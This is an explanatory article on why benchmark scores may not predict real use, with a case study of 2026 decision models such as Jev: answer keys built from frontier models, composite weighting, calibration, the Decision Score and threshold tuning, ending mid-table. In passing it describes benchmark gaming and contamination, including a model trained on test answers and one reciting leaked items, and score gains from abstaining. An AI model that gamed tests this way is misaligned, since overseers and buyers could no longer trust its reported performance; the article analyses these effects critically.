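# Why benchmark scores may not predict how new kinds of AI model perform in real use

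## What a benchmark score claims, and how a new kind of model gets its first tests

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, a model has to name the handwritten digit in each of a set of small greyscale images, and its score is the share it gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem, data split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entrants.

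Most people see only the leaderboard. Developers quote it when they release a model, and buyers and researchers choose from the top of it. A new kind of model has no leaderboard of its own at launch. Decision models, which return a probability for each of a caller's fixed options and write no text, had none when they appeared in September 2026. Somebody has to put the first tests together quickly, often from tests made for something else. The resulting rankings have matched performance on the work people need done for some kinds of model but not for others.

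Even long-established kinds of model have tests of mixed quality. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers, sorts the complaints in about 100 critical studies into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial motives. Because the researchers chose papers whose main subject is criticism, the review is a poor guide to how often these problems occur. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of frequency. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

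The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but stayed hard for only months. The report treats company-reported scores as accurate, but notes that outside testers have sometimes measured lower ones.

### The terms

An *evaluation suite* is a set of benchmarks that testers run together. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, for example, uses more than 50 datasets in eight categories to test models that turn text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. A *composite index* is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks language models by how well they call outside tools, gives 40% of the weight to agentic tasks (web search and memory) and 30% to multi-turn conversations, and splits the rest among three other categories.

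A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Eriksson and colleagues retell a case in which a model predicted collapsed lungs from X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive training images also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers removed those images. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, though this could be as little as an argument for the design. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a stricter standard and finds that few benchmarks, if any, have met it.

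*Predictive validity* is the question of whether a test score forecasts results on some other task that matters. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 language models on four commonsense benchmarks and on eight further tasks that call for unstated everyday knowledge. The benchmark scores helped most with two of the eight, reasoning about false beliefs and judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. They were close to useless for sarcasm and for a task called CEI. (CEI had only 31 items, so some of that failure may be noise.)

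Scores can also be misleadingly high. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. In 2023, GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from the programming site Codeforces that were published before 5 September 2021, but none published later. *Gaming* means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, such as by drilling a model on a benchmark's answer format. A developer can do that without seeing any test questions. A *private test set* is hidden from developers. For example, the organiser might run every model itself and return only a score.

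A private test can still stop being useful through *saturation*, when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, the top 15 models in early 2026 all scored above 87%, with just over four points between the highest and lowest. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 29 of 60 benchmarks highly saturated. The private benchmarks had fared no better than the public ones, but only four were private, so that comparison is weak.

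A *baseline* is a simple or existing method that a new model has to beat for its score to be meaningful. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 asked entrants to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. A score of 1 was perfect, and 0 was no better than the baseline of guessing the average every time. Among 160 submissions, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for job loss. Because 0 represents the baseline, readers can tell that even the best predictions of job loss were barely better than guessing the average.

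### Building a suite when the models are weeks old

Somebody first has to decide what the models are for. With an older class of model, they can look at how customers use it and what they complain about, but with a new one they have only the launch announcement and guesswork. Such guesses can be badly wrong even in a settled field. A study that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that most of the medical benchmarks then available did not meet the needs clinicians said they had for AI, and that no benchmark existed for the tasks they most urgently requested.

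The builders next choose the tasks. A random sample of real work would be ideal, but that work has not happened yet, so they borrow tasks or write their own. Borrowing is common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. But borrowed tasks still reflect the purpose they were written for. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large ones. Borrowed tasks have also been public for years, so they are more likely to have contaminated a model's training data.

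Writing new tasks avoids this, but in the first weeks the people best placed to write them are the models' developers. Even a developer that doesn't cheat will naturally write the sort of tasks it had in mind when it built its model, and its rivals may have built theirs for other tasks. Eriksson and colleagues note that new benchmarks are commonly released together with new models, and if a model becomes popular, its benchmark can become a standard by accident.

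The builders then write the answer key, which can be less reliable than one might expect. About 20% of the images in ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of the progress in computer vision, have more than one plausible label, but the key accepts only one. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The 42% is probably not the error rate of the whole test, because the underlying chart plots "precision at 50", which usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved invalid. For a new class of model, few people have long experience of what a good output looks like. Builders may be tempted to let an existing language model write the key, but the test may then reward agreement with that model.

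Input format can change a benchmark score by more than the gap between two models. On the original MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, changes in the wording of the prompt moved scores by 4 to 5%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were about 1% apart. On MMLU-Pro the same two models were 9% apart. When testers borrow a benchmark for a new kind of model, they have to convert it into input the model accepts, and in the first weeks there is no convention for doing this. Each choice, such as how much context to give or how to order the options, can help one model and hurt another.

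A benchmark's builders decide what counts as success when they choose the metric. ImageNet's main contest allowed five guesses per image and gave full marks if any of them matched the image's label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer" and four absurd answers got full marks, while one that guessed two closely related breeds and some objects that were in the picture got nothing. A new kind of model also has few baselines. A simple rule or an older model may already do the job as well, but until somebody tests it on the same tasks under the same conditions, readers can't tell whether a score of 80 is an improvement.

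Then the parts need weights, and the weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80 on looking things up and 60 on dialogue, and model B scores 65 and 75. If lookup counts for 60% of the index, A wins by 72 to 69. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 71 to 68. It makes sense to weight each task by its share of real use, but nobody knows those shares yet. More elaborate ways of merging scores do not solve this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale of capability, but its authors concede that the scale inherits the flaws of the underlying tests.

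Finally, the builders publish a ranking, usually without error bars. For a model that answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). At 80% on 500 questions, that is 1.8 points. If their scores are treated as independent, two such models must differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Early suites are often small, and the leader's margin is often narrow. Once published, the ranking also becomes a target, and Eriksson and colleagues report that the incentive to rig results is strong exactly where good established tests are missing.

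### A lower score is not the same as a different order

When models move from a benchmark to real work, all of them may do worse, whether or not their order changes. This is a *level gap*. The model that led on the benchmark may also trail on the real task, which is a *rank reversal*. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Benchmark score | Real use, level gap only | Real use, rank reversal |
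|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| B | 84 | 64 | 72 |
| C | 78 | 58 | 65 |

The three models average 64 in both real-use columns, so readers of a study that reported only the average drop of 20 points could not tell a level gap alone from a rank reversal, and a buyer needs to know which it is. With a level gap alone, A is still the best choice, but the buyer should plan for a score of 70 and budget for more checking, or buy nothing if the present method already scores 75. With a rank reversal, anyone who trusted the leaderboard has bought the worst of the three. Subtracting 20 points from every score would not have helped them avoid this, and only a trial on their own tasks would have.

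*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports both patterns. On 89 coding tasks, slightly altering the requirements or starting code lowered Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, so Kimi stayed ahead. In a separate test of four other models across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average, 85.2, but it could recite many of the test questions with their answers. When the researchers marked every such leaked item wrong, its average dropped to 68.6 and it came last. This rule also denies credit for questions the model might have solved unaided, so last place may understate its ability, but a buyer can learn little from a first place that depends on recited answers.

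Memorising test answers can change how models rank if it raises some models' scores more than others'. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, point out that if every model has memorised a test to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. They found almost no reordering among 47 older public models. But a model that researchers had deliberately trained on the test answers fell 17 places on GSM8K when the questions were reworded.

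### From "A scores above B" to "A will serve me better"

Readers of a ranking make this step without noticing it. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M ∧ A → I: a measurement M supports an inference I only together with a set of assumptions A. Adapted to a buyer with two models to choose from, the assumptions come to roughly these:

1. The difference between the two scores is bigger than chance would produce, on items that fairly sample what the test is about.
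2. Neither model gained more than the other from contamination or gaming.
3. The order would be the same on other reasonable tests of the same ability, and under other reasonable metrics.
4. The tasks, the answer key and the metric stand for the buyer's actual work.
5. The buyer will run the models much as the testers did, with similar prompts, tools and computing budget. (Often not so, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out.)
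6. A higher score is what the buyer wants, after price, speed and the cost of particular kinds of error.

The inference fails if any one of its assumptions is false, but some assumptions are easier to check than others. Anyone who knows the number of questions can estimate the sampling error on launch day, and outsiders with access to the questions can reword them and see whether the scores change. It is harder to check whether the tasks represent the real work, because that requires results from the work itself. Only 31.2% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, even though most were of established kinds.

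## How the first test suites for decision models were built

A decision model takes a block of text or data, called the *state*, and one or more *typed questions*, each with a fixed set of allowed answers. It returns a probability for every allowed answer. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a recorded request to Jev, the first model of this kind. The state was a support ticket from a customer whose third payout of the week had bounced and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev answered four questions about it in 0.45 seconds:

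| Question | Allowed answers | Jev's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? | billing, technical, account, sales | billing | 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | yes, no | yes | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry | frustrated | 0.66 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | yes, no | no | 0.93 |

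A program can act on these numbers directly. It could, for example, send the ticket to billing if the probability is above 0.9 and pass it to a person otherwise. When Jevals put the same questions to a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model took 1.38 seconds and wrote four lines of text, which a program would have to parse first. The text gave the customer's mood as "Frustrated" with no sign of doubt. Jev gave its top answer a probability of 0.66 and also reported an average level of 2.34. If "calm" counts as 0 and "angry" as 3, the remaining 0.34 must have gone to "angry" (2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34).

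TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco start-up, released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Its chief executive, Diogo Almeida, had earlier worked at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with Maggie Appleton that "decision model" was a better name, and it was the one used in later test suites.

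Imitations and rivals followed quickly. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) counts more than 3,000 Jev-related code repositories on GitHub within five days. On 13 October, Smith (2026) reported a competitor from Microsoft in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. A week later, Saha (2026) listed others from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*. Buyers had very little information to help them choose among these models.

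### What TypeSafe offered as evidence

Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, claimed that Jev is about as intelligent as existing language models on suitable tasks, and two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient. Anyone with access can check the speed by timing a call, and the published price is $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Almeida also claimed that Jev can't hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that a model restricted to choosing from a list can't return anything else, but it can still choose the wrong item.

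For automation, the most important claim is that a model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. If that holds, a programmer can set a threshold and know roughly how many errors will get past it. A tester can check calibration by grouping a model's answers by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share of answers in each group that were right. Four days after the launch, paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, found neither a published calibration curve for Jev nor a paper.

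TypeSafe tested the accuracy of Jev and six language models on four workflows, including customer service and invoice processing. In the results that Botmonster Tech reproduces, Jev scored 67.8%, level with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and behind OpenAI's Sol (74.1%) and Anthropic's Opus 5 (73.1%). Jev cost $0.0004 a case, compared with $0.0033 for the next cheapest model, OpenAI's Luna.

TypeSafe advertises Jev as 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper. Both figures come from the same tests, but they appear to compare Jev with two different models. The speed figure fits a comparison with Sonnet 5, the slowest model tested (78.1 seconds against Jev's 0.4), and the cost figure fits a comparison with Opus 5, the most expensive ($0.1761 a case). Jev was still about 32 times faster and 8 times cheaper than Luna, which scored one point lower.

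The accuracy figures need more care because TypeSafe built the answer key by averaging the answers of two frontier models at high thinking settings, rather than using human answers. paddo identifies the models as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Jev's 67.8% is therefore the rate at which it agreed with those two models, and the tests do not show how often they were right. TypeSafe's own staff wrote the workflows, which the company disclosed along with the source of the answer key.

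Errors in the reference answers could change the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the reference answers were right and that every answer is either right or wrong. Jev's accuracy would be 57.8% if all the reference errors fell on cases where Jev agreed with the reference, and 77.8% if they all fell on cases where Jev disagreed and gave the correct answer. By the same reasoning, Sol's accuracy would be between 64.1% and 84.1%. The two ranges overlap by more than 13 points, so Jev could be more accurate than Sol.

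The choice of reference models may also have biased the comparison. All six language models tested came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which also made the two reference models. Models from the same company may make similar mistakes, which would have helped the language models against Jev. If Jev was trained on the outputs of either reference model, that would have biased the results in its favour. TypeSafe has not published a model card that might show whether it was.

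Agreement with a strong model is still worth measuring. A company that already pays a frontier model to sort its tickets, and is happy with the results, mainly wants to know how often a cheaper model would give the same answers. But the test can't show that Jev beats the reference models at anything, since every case where Jev is right and they are wrong counts against Jev. The average also doesn't show how much scores differ between tasks. Jev scored 76.0% on customer service, the second-best result, but 61.8% on invoice processing, 17 points below Sol. TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

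In October TypeSafe published a customer's test that used human choices instead. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, has a model score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. Across 150 roles, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model it replaced. The difference was not statistically significant, but the cost per 1,000 candidates fell from about 76 cents to 9. A test of this kind can only count candidates whom managers saw, so a good candidate whom an earlier filter rejected would not count as an error for either model.

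### JevBench and the weight of price

Outsiders had their own test suite within days. On 20 September the comparison site Benchmark Heaven scored 21 systems on version 1.2 of its test, JevBench. *Jev-class decision models* (2026) describes the test as 534 decisions in four tiers: easy, standard, judge and hard. A system's Intelligence figure is its weighted accuracy over the tiers. Jev got every easy item and 99% of the standard items right. These two tiers carry 42% of the weight, so much of the Intelligence figure is near saturation. Jev got 74.1% of the 220 hard items right, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

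Benchmark Heaven scores models on Intelligence, Calibration, Speed and Cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100 and with equal weight. It combines the four scores using a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, so one low score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average.

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | JevBench score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
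| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 | 1 |
| SemIf (an open rebuild of Jev) | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 74.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 | 15 |

Luna and DeepSeek, both general language models, beat Jev on Intelligence and Calibration. If the score used only those two axes, DeepSeek would rank first with about 96, Luna second with 93 and Jev third with 86. Jev leads overall because of its price and speed. That ranking may suit a buyer with millions of easy decisions, but it would mislead one with a few thousand hard ones.

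One unranked entry shows how much price affects the score. Classifier.dev is a service that runs Jev, so Benchmark Heaven left it out of the ranking to avoid listing the same model twice. It scored 84.8, more than nine points above Jev itself, mostly because its subscription works out at $0.0033 per 1,000 decisions if a customer uses it fully, compared with $0.040 for Jev.

Many of the inputs are also guesses. Most of the open systems had no measured cost, so Benchmark Heaven estimated what a large provider would charge for them. For demo and self-hosted systems, it doubled the measured delay to imitate a busy service, which it calls "an assumption, not a measurement". SemIf trails Jev by 0.7 points and would have ranked first if its estimated cost score had been two or three points higher. Judging by other systems' cost scores, a price estimate about 15% lower would have been enough.

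Benchmark Heaven also found that input format affected scores. One open rebuild scored 72% on yes/no questions about whether an answer was right. When the two options were reversed, the same model scored 21%, so a tester who used only that order would have concluded that it did worse than random guessing.

### Public datasets and private tests

The Jev Decision Index, an unofficial leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ranks Jev alongside open imitations of it. Public benchmarks make up 20% of the full score, private tests of the same skills 50%, and private tasks from new domains 30%. These figures come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), a machine-written article, so they deserve some caution.

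This division is sensible because the parts can expose different faults. If a model does well on public questions but badly on private ones that test the same skills, its developer has probably tuned it to the public set. If it does badly only in the new domains, its skills are real but narrow. However, outsiders can't check the secret questions or their answer keys, so they have to trust the maintainers.

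In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, JEVal, entirely from existing datasets. They looked for datasets with a clear decision and a limited set of outcomes, and left out tasks whose meaning would change when converted to the benchmark's format. Two experts removed unsuitable items and kept only datasets whose answers people had verified by hand. The team then rewrote each item as a state, an instruction and a list of options. They created options for datasets that had none, and shuffled the order of the options so that a model could not gain by favouring one position. They sampled at most 200 items per subtask from more than 202,000 candidates, which left 11,257 items from 36 datasets in 10 domains.

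JEVal's 10,938 Choice and yes/no questions are enough to measure small differences between models, with a standard error of 0.4 points at 78% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna came first with 80.9%, and Jev scored 78.4%. The 2.5-point gap is narrow but unlikely to be due to chance. Jev and other strong decision models did best when the input contained the evidence they needed. They fell behind language models in medicine, finance and law, where the questions require specialist knowledge that isn't in the input.

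The best decision model on JEVal, SII-Decision-27B, scored 79.2%. Duan and colleagues had trained it themselves, and a developer who knows the test format in advance has an advantage over others. That doesn't make the result wrong, and both the data and the model are public.

JEVal also shows why calibration alone is a poor guide. Duan and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence, then averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Jev's average gap was 0.053. A small open model, Kev-0.8b, had a smaller gap of 0.043 but answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly. A weak model can be well calibrated if its stated confidence is as low as its accuracy, much as a forecaster can be by announcing a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

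The *Brier score* penalises both faults. For a single answer it is (*p* − *c*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Testers average this over all answers, and a lower score is better. Duan and colleagues add up the squared errors for all the options, not only the chosen one. If a model gives three options 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is right, the chosen answer contributes 0.09 but the full sum is 0.14, so Brier scores from different suites are often not comparable. On the full version Jev scored 0.287 and Kev-0.8b scored 0.617, the order most buyers would expect.

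Jev was better calibrated on JEVal than any of the language models. But in separate experiments with known probabilities, Duan and colleagues found that decision models often correctly picked the most likely outcome but substantially overstated its probability. Good calibration on a benchmark may therefore not carry over to real use, which matters to buyers who need the probability itself, for example to price a risk.

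### The Artificial Analysis Decision Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has already revised its index for decision models twice. Version 1 gave equal weight to four tests, all from work on language models. Version 2, launched on 8 November, added three new tests and dropped an old one (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Component | What it tests | Weight in v1 | Weight in v2 and v2.1 |
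|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip (private) | Decisions and facts from 1,500 documents | – | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision (private) | Factual knowledge, with an "I don't know" option | 25% | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | Very hard academic questions | 25% | 15% |
| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | Judgements about workplace documents | – | 15% |
| AA-Symmetry | Whether answers survive rewording | – | 15% |
| When2Call | Tool calling | 25% | 10% |
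| WildGuardTest | Spotting harmful content | 25% | – |

Artificial Analysis wanted the index to reflect real use better and to be harder to game. The private share rose from 25% to 45%, almost entirely because of AA-Paperclip, whose résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers resemble what an office might process. Artificial Analysis dropped WildGuardTest because it was saturated. HLE-MultiChoice gained an option to decline, and both it and AA-Omniscience-Decision now phrase that option in ten different ways, which makes it harder to train a model to recognise one stock phrase. The new headline metric rewards calibration.

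One of the new parts, EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA, is Artificial Analysis' own implementation of a benchmark that TypeSafe designed. This brings back an old problem, because 15% of the index depends on one competitor's idea of what decision models are for. Artificial Analysis lists the current version, 2.1, with the same six parts and weights, except that AA-Symmetry has been revised.

Artificial Analysis reports price and speed separately, whereas Benchmark Heaven includes them in the score, and this difference reverses the ranking. In Artificial Analysis's November results, the language models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna led with scores of 77 and 76, both at maximum effort. The best decision models, Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2, scored 73. Luna cost $1,530 per million tasks and took 11 seconds per task, while Drex Max cost $102 and took about a quarter of a second. A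 buyer who read only the rankings would therefore conclude that decision models are ahead from JevBench but behind from the Decision Index, although both suites found much the same pattern of cheaper, faster and somewhat less accurate models.

Token prices can also be misleading. GLiDE's price per token is only a third higher than Drex Max's, but a million tasks cost $780 with GLiDE, nearly eight times as much as with Drex Max. GLiDE users pay for a document again with every question, while Drex Max users pay for it once for all their questions.

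### How the Decision Score treats doubt

The new headline metric is the *Decision Score*. For each question, Artificial Analysis computes

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the probability the model gives its chosen answer and *c* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns between 50 and 100, and more the more confident the model was. A wrong answer earns between 50 and 0, and less the more confident the model was. Since (*p* − *c*)² is the Brier score of one answer, the average over a whole test is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

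The formula follows from how people use decision models. A program acts on an answer if *p* is above some threshold *t*, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a more capable model. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 − *t*, acting on a wrong one loses *t*, and passing the question on gains nothing. Acting then breaks even exactly when the chance of being right is *t*. The average gain over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is *pc* − *p*²/2. Multiplying this by 100 and adding 50 gives the Decision Score, because *c*² equals *c* when *c* is 0 or 1.

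Now suppose that a model has a chance *q* of being right and states *p*. Its expected score is

50 × (1 + *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²)

The last term penalizes a model for stating a confidence above or below its real chance of being right. The best strategy is therefore to state *p* = *q*. A calibrated model does this and scores 50 × (1 + *q*²) on average. That is 90.5 points if it is right 90% of the time, 62.5 if it is right half the time, and 50.5 if it is right 10% of the time, so a model that is rarely right still scores about 50 if it reports its confidence accurately.

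Overconfidence lowers the score. A model that is right 9% of the time but always states 0.5 has an expected score of 50 × (1 + 0.0081 − 0.1681), which is 42. It could gain about eight points by stating 0.09, without answering any more questions correctly, and nearly as many by declining to answer. Any probability a model puts on "I don't know" lowers *p*, and as *p* approaches zero the score approaches 50 whether or not the underlying answer was right.

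A model also scores higher when its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Take two models that each get half the questions right. One gives a confidence of 0.5 every time and scores 62.5. The other answers half the questions with certainty, all correctly, and declines the rest. It scores 100 on the questions it answers and 50 on those it declines, for an average of 75. A business would rightly prefer the second model because it can automate half the work with no errors.

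The choice of metric has already changed rankings. On AA-Paperclip, Cloudflare's Clef got 36% of documents fully right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%. But Celeris had the better Brier score, 0.15 to Clef's 0.27 (lower is better), so their combined scores are both 54.5. Over the whole index, GLiDE leads Drex Max by 60 to 58 on measures that ignore confidence, but Drex Max is narrowly ahead on the Decision Score. The measures that ignore confidence are more useful to a buyer who will act on every answer, while the Decision Score suits one who can send doubtful cases elsewhere.

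### Higher scores from abstaining

Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 took first place among decision models in December with 77 points on the Decision Index, up from 73 for Snap 1.2. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) notes that its gain on HLE-MultiChoice came from abstaining more often. Of all the questions, Snap 1.2 attempted 50% and got 9% right, while Snap 1.3 attempted 22% and got 2% right.

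Out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from 9 to 2 and wrong answers from 41 to 20, and the model declined the rest. With accuracy at 2%, the formula caps Snap 1.3's score on this component at about 51, while a program that declined every question would get 50.

There is a good case for what Snap 1.3 does, because a model should indicate when it can't answer a question. These exam questions are among the hardest anyone has assembled, and Snap 1.2 got more than four in five of its attempts wrong. If a person or a stronger model is available to step in, 21 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions is a real improvement.

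Snap 1.3 got its higher score while answering fewer questions, though a reader of the leaderboard could easily assume it answered more. It gave 7 fewer right answers and 21 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement only if one right answer is worth less than avoiding three wrong ones. The share of attempted questions it got right also fell, from 18% to 9%.

However, HLE-MultiChoice explains little of Snap's overall 4-point rise. Snap's score rose by 11 points on AA-Symmetry and by 6 on AA-Paperclip, and after weighting, these two gains account for about 3.5 points of the overall rise. Snap's answers on AA-Paperclip improved, with the share of documents it got fully right rising from 62% to 69%.

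Abstention had a larger effect on AA-Symmetry in November. This test asks 120 questions in different forms, with the options reordered, the labels swapped or the question negated. Under the current rules, a question scores zero if the model's top option changes between forms. Otherwise, the score falls as the probability of that option varies more. For example, if the probability ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 on a question with four options, the range is 0.3. Dividing this by 0.75, the difference between chance (0.25) and certainty (1), gives 0.4. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.6, or a score of 60.

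Baseten's Mammoth 27B scored 96 and kept the same answer across variations on 99% of questions, while Drex Max did so on 91% and Clef on 67%. Artificial Analysis attributes the lead of Baseten's models to how often they abstained, choosing "I don't know" with high confidence however the question was worded. A model that can't answer a question reliably should abstain under every wording, and a model that declines one version but answers another is hard to build on. But where "I don't know" is an option, a program that always chose it would be perfectly consistent and useless, so the consistency score needs to be read alongside the share of questions a model answers.

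### When every answer has to be right

Each document in AA-Paperclip comes with 15 questions, five that require a decision and ten that require extracting a fact. A document counts as correct only if all 15 answers are right. Drex Max got 97% of the individual answers right, close to Claude Haiku 5.5's 99%. But it got all 15 right for only 63% of documents, compared with 92% for Haiku.

If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 15 answers in a document are right is 0.97¹⁵, or 63%. That chance rises to 86% if accuracy per answer is 99%, and to 93% if it is 99.5%. Haiku's 92% is about what an accuracy just under 99.5% would produce, which rounds down to 99%. A two-point gap in accuracy per answer therefore becomes a 29-point gap in the share of documents with every answer right.

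Most of Drex Max's failures were in the decisions. It got all five decisions right on 71% of documents and all ten facts right on 88%. If errors are independent, its accuracy was about 93% per decision and 99% per fact. A suite that pooled the answers would therefore have produced a score of 97%, mostly because of the easier extraction questions, even though the model is noticeably weaker at the decisions it is sold to make.

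The right figure depends on how the answers are used. If a company uses each answer separately, say to tag documents for a search engine, the right figure is 97%. If one wrong field means paying the wrong amount on an invoice, the company should plan for errors in 37% of documents. Confidence compounds in the same way, because Artificial Analysis multiplies the 15 probabilities to get the model's confidence in a document. If the probability is 0.99 for every answer, the confidence for the document is 86%, so slightly overstated confidence in each answer can greatly overstate confidence in the document.

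Duan and colleagues let Jev choose an agent's next action in τ-bench, which tests agents on long conversations that require tools. The median episode took less time, but the agent completed fewer tasks, mainly because small errors accumulated from step to step.

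## How decision models ranked on other tasks

Soon after Jev's launch, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn ran the largest independent test of the model, reported in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They used 37 public datasets covering more than 200 language varieties, with tasks ranging from routing bank queries to spotting unfair contract terms. The 346,009 requests cost $9.15. For each dataset, they wrote one question template, tried it on 20 practice examples and then froze it, so nobody could adjust the wording after seeing the results.

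The Bonn group sent the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next word or letter. The group gave each option a short code such as A, B or C, told the model to reply with the code only, and read off the probabilities of the codes without letting it write a reply. The result has the same form as Jev's output.

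### Ahead on 27 of 37 datasets

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. It beat Gemma on all 37. Jev and Qwen differed by less than two points on 22 of the datasets, which a user would hardly notice, so the count makes the gap between them look larger than it is. Their 95% intervals did not overlap on 11 datasets, and Jev led on all of them.

The setup also favoured Jev somewhat. The group had written the templates for Jev and ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off. They expect reasoning would have raised Qwen's accuracy, at a higher cost.

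Jev's scores varied far more between languages than between the two models. On a reading-comprehension test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%, it got 97.2% right in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

### The default cut-off can pick the winner

On UNFAIR-ToS, a set of clauses from online terms of service, Jev answers eight yes/no questions about each clause, one for each kind of unfair term. Most clauses contain no unfair terms. Across datasets of this kind, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but "yes" was the right answer only 4.1% of the time, so the usual 50% cut-off for counting an answer as a yes produces many false positives.

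Deußer and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each question using 1,000 training examples, then applied it unchanged to the test set. They measured the effect with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (the share of flagged items that should be flagged) and *R* is recall (the share of items that should be flagged that are). On UNFAIR-ToS, the new cut-offs raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 without any change to the model.

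Tuning helped Qwen as well, but not equally, and on two datasets it changed which model came first:

| Dataset (F1 score) | Jev at 0.5 | Qwen at 0.5 | Jev, tuned | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFAIR-ToS, unfair terms | 0.499 | 0.582 | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| GoEmotions, 28 emotions in comments | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.353 | 0.323 |
| ToxicChat, attempts to bypass safety rules | 0.717 | 0.743 | 0.833 | 0.726 |
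| AGB-DE, void clauses in German contracts | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.179 |

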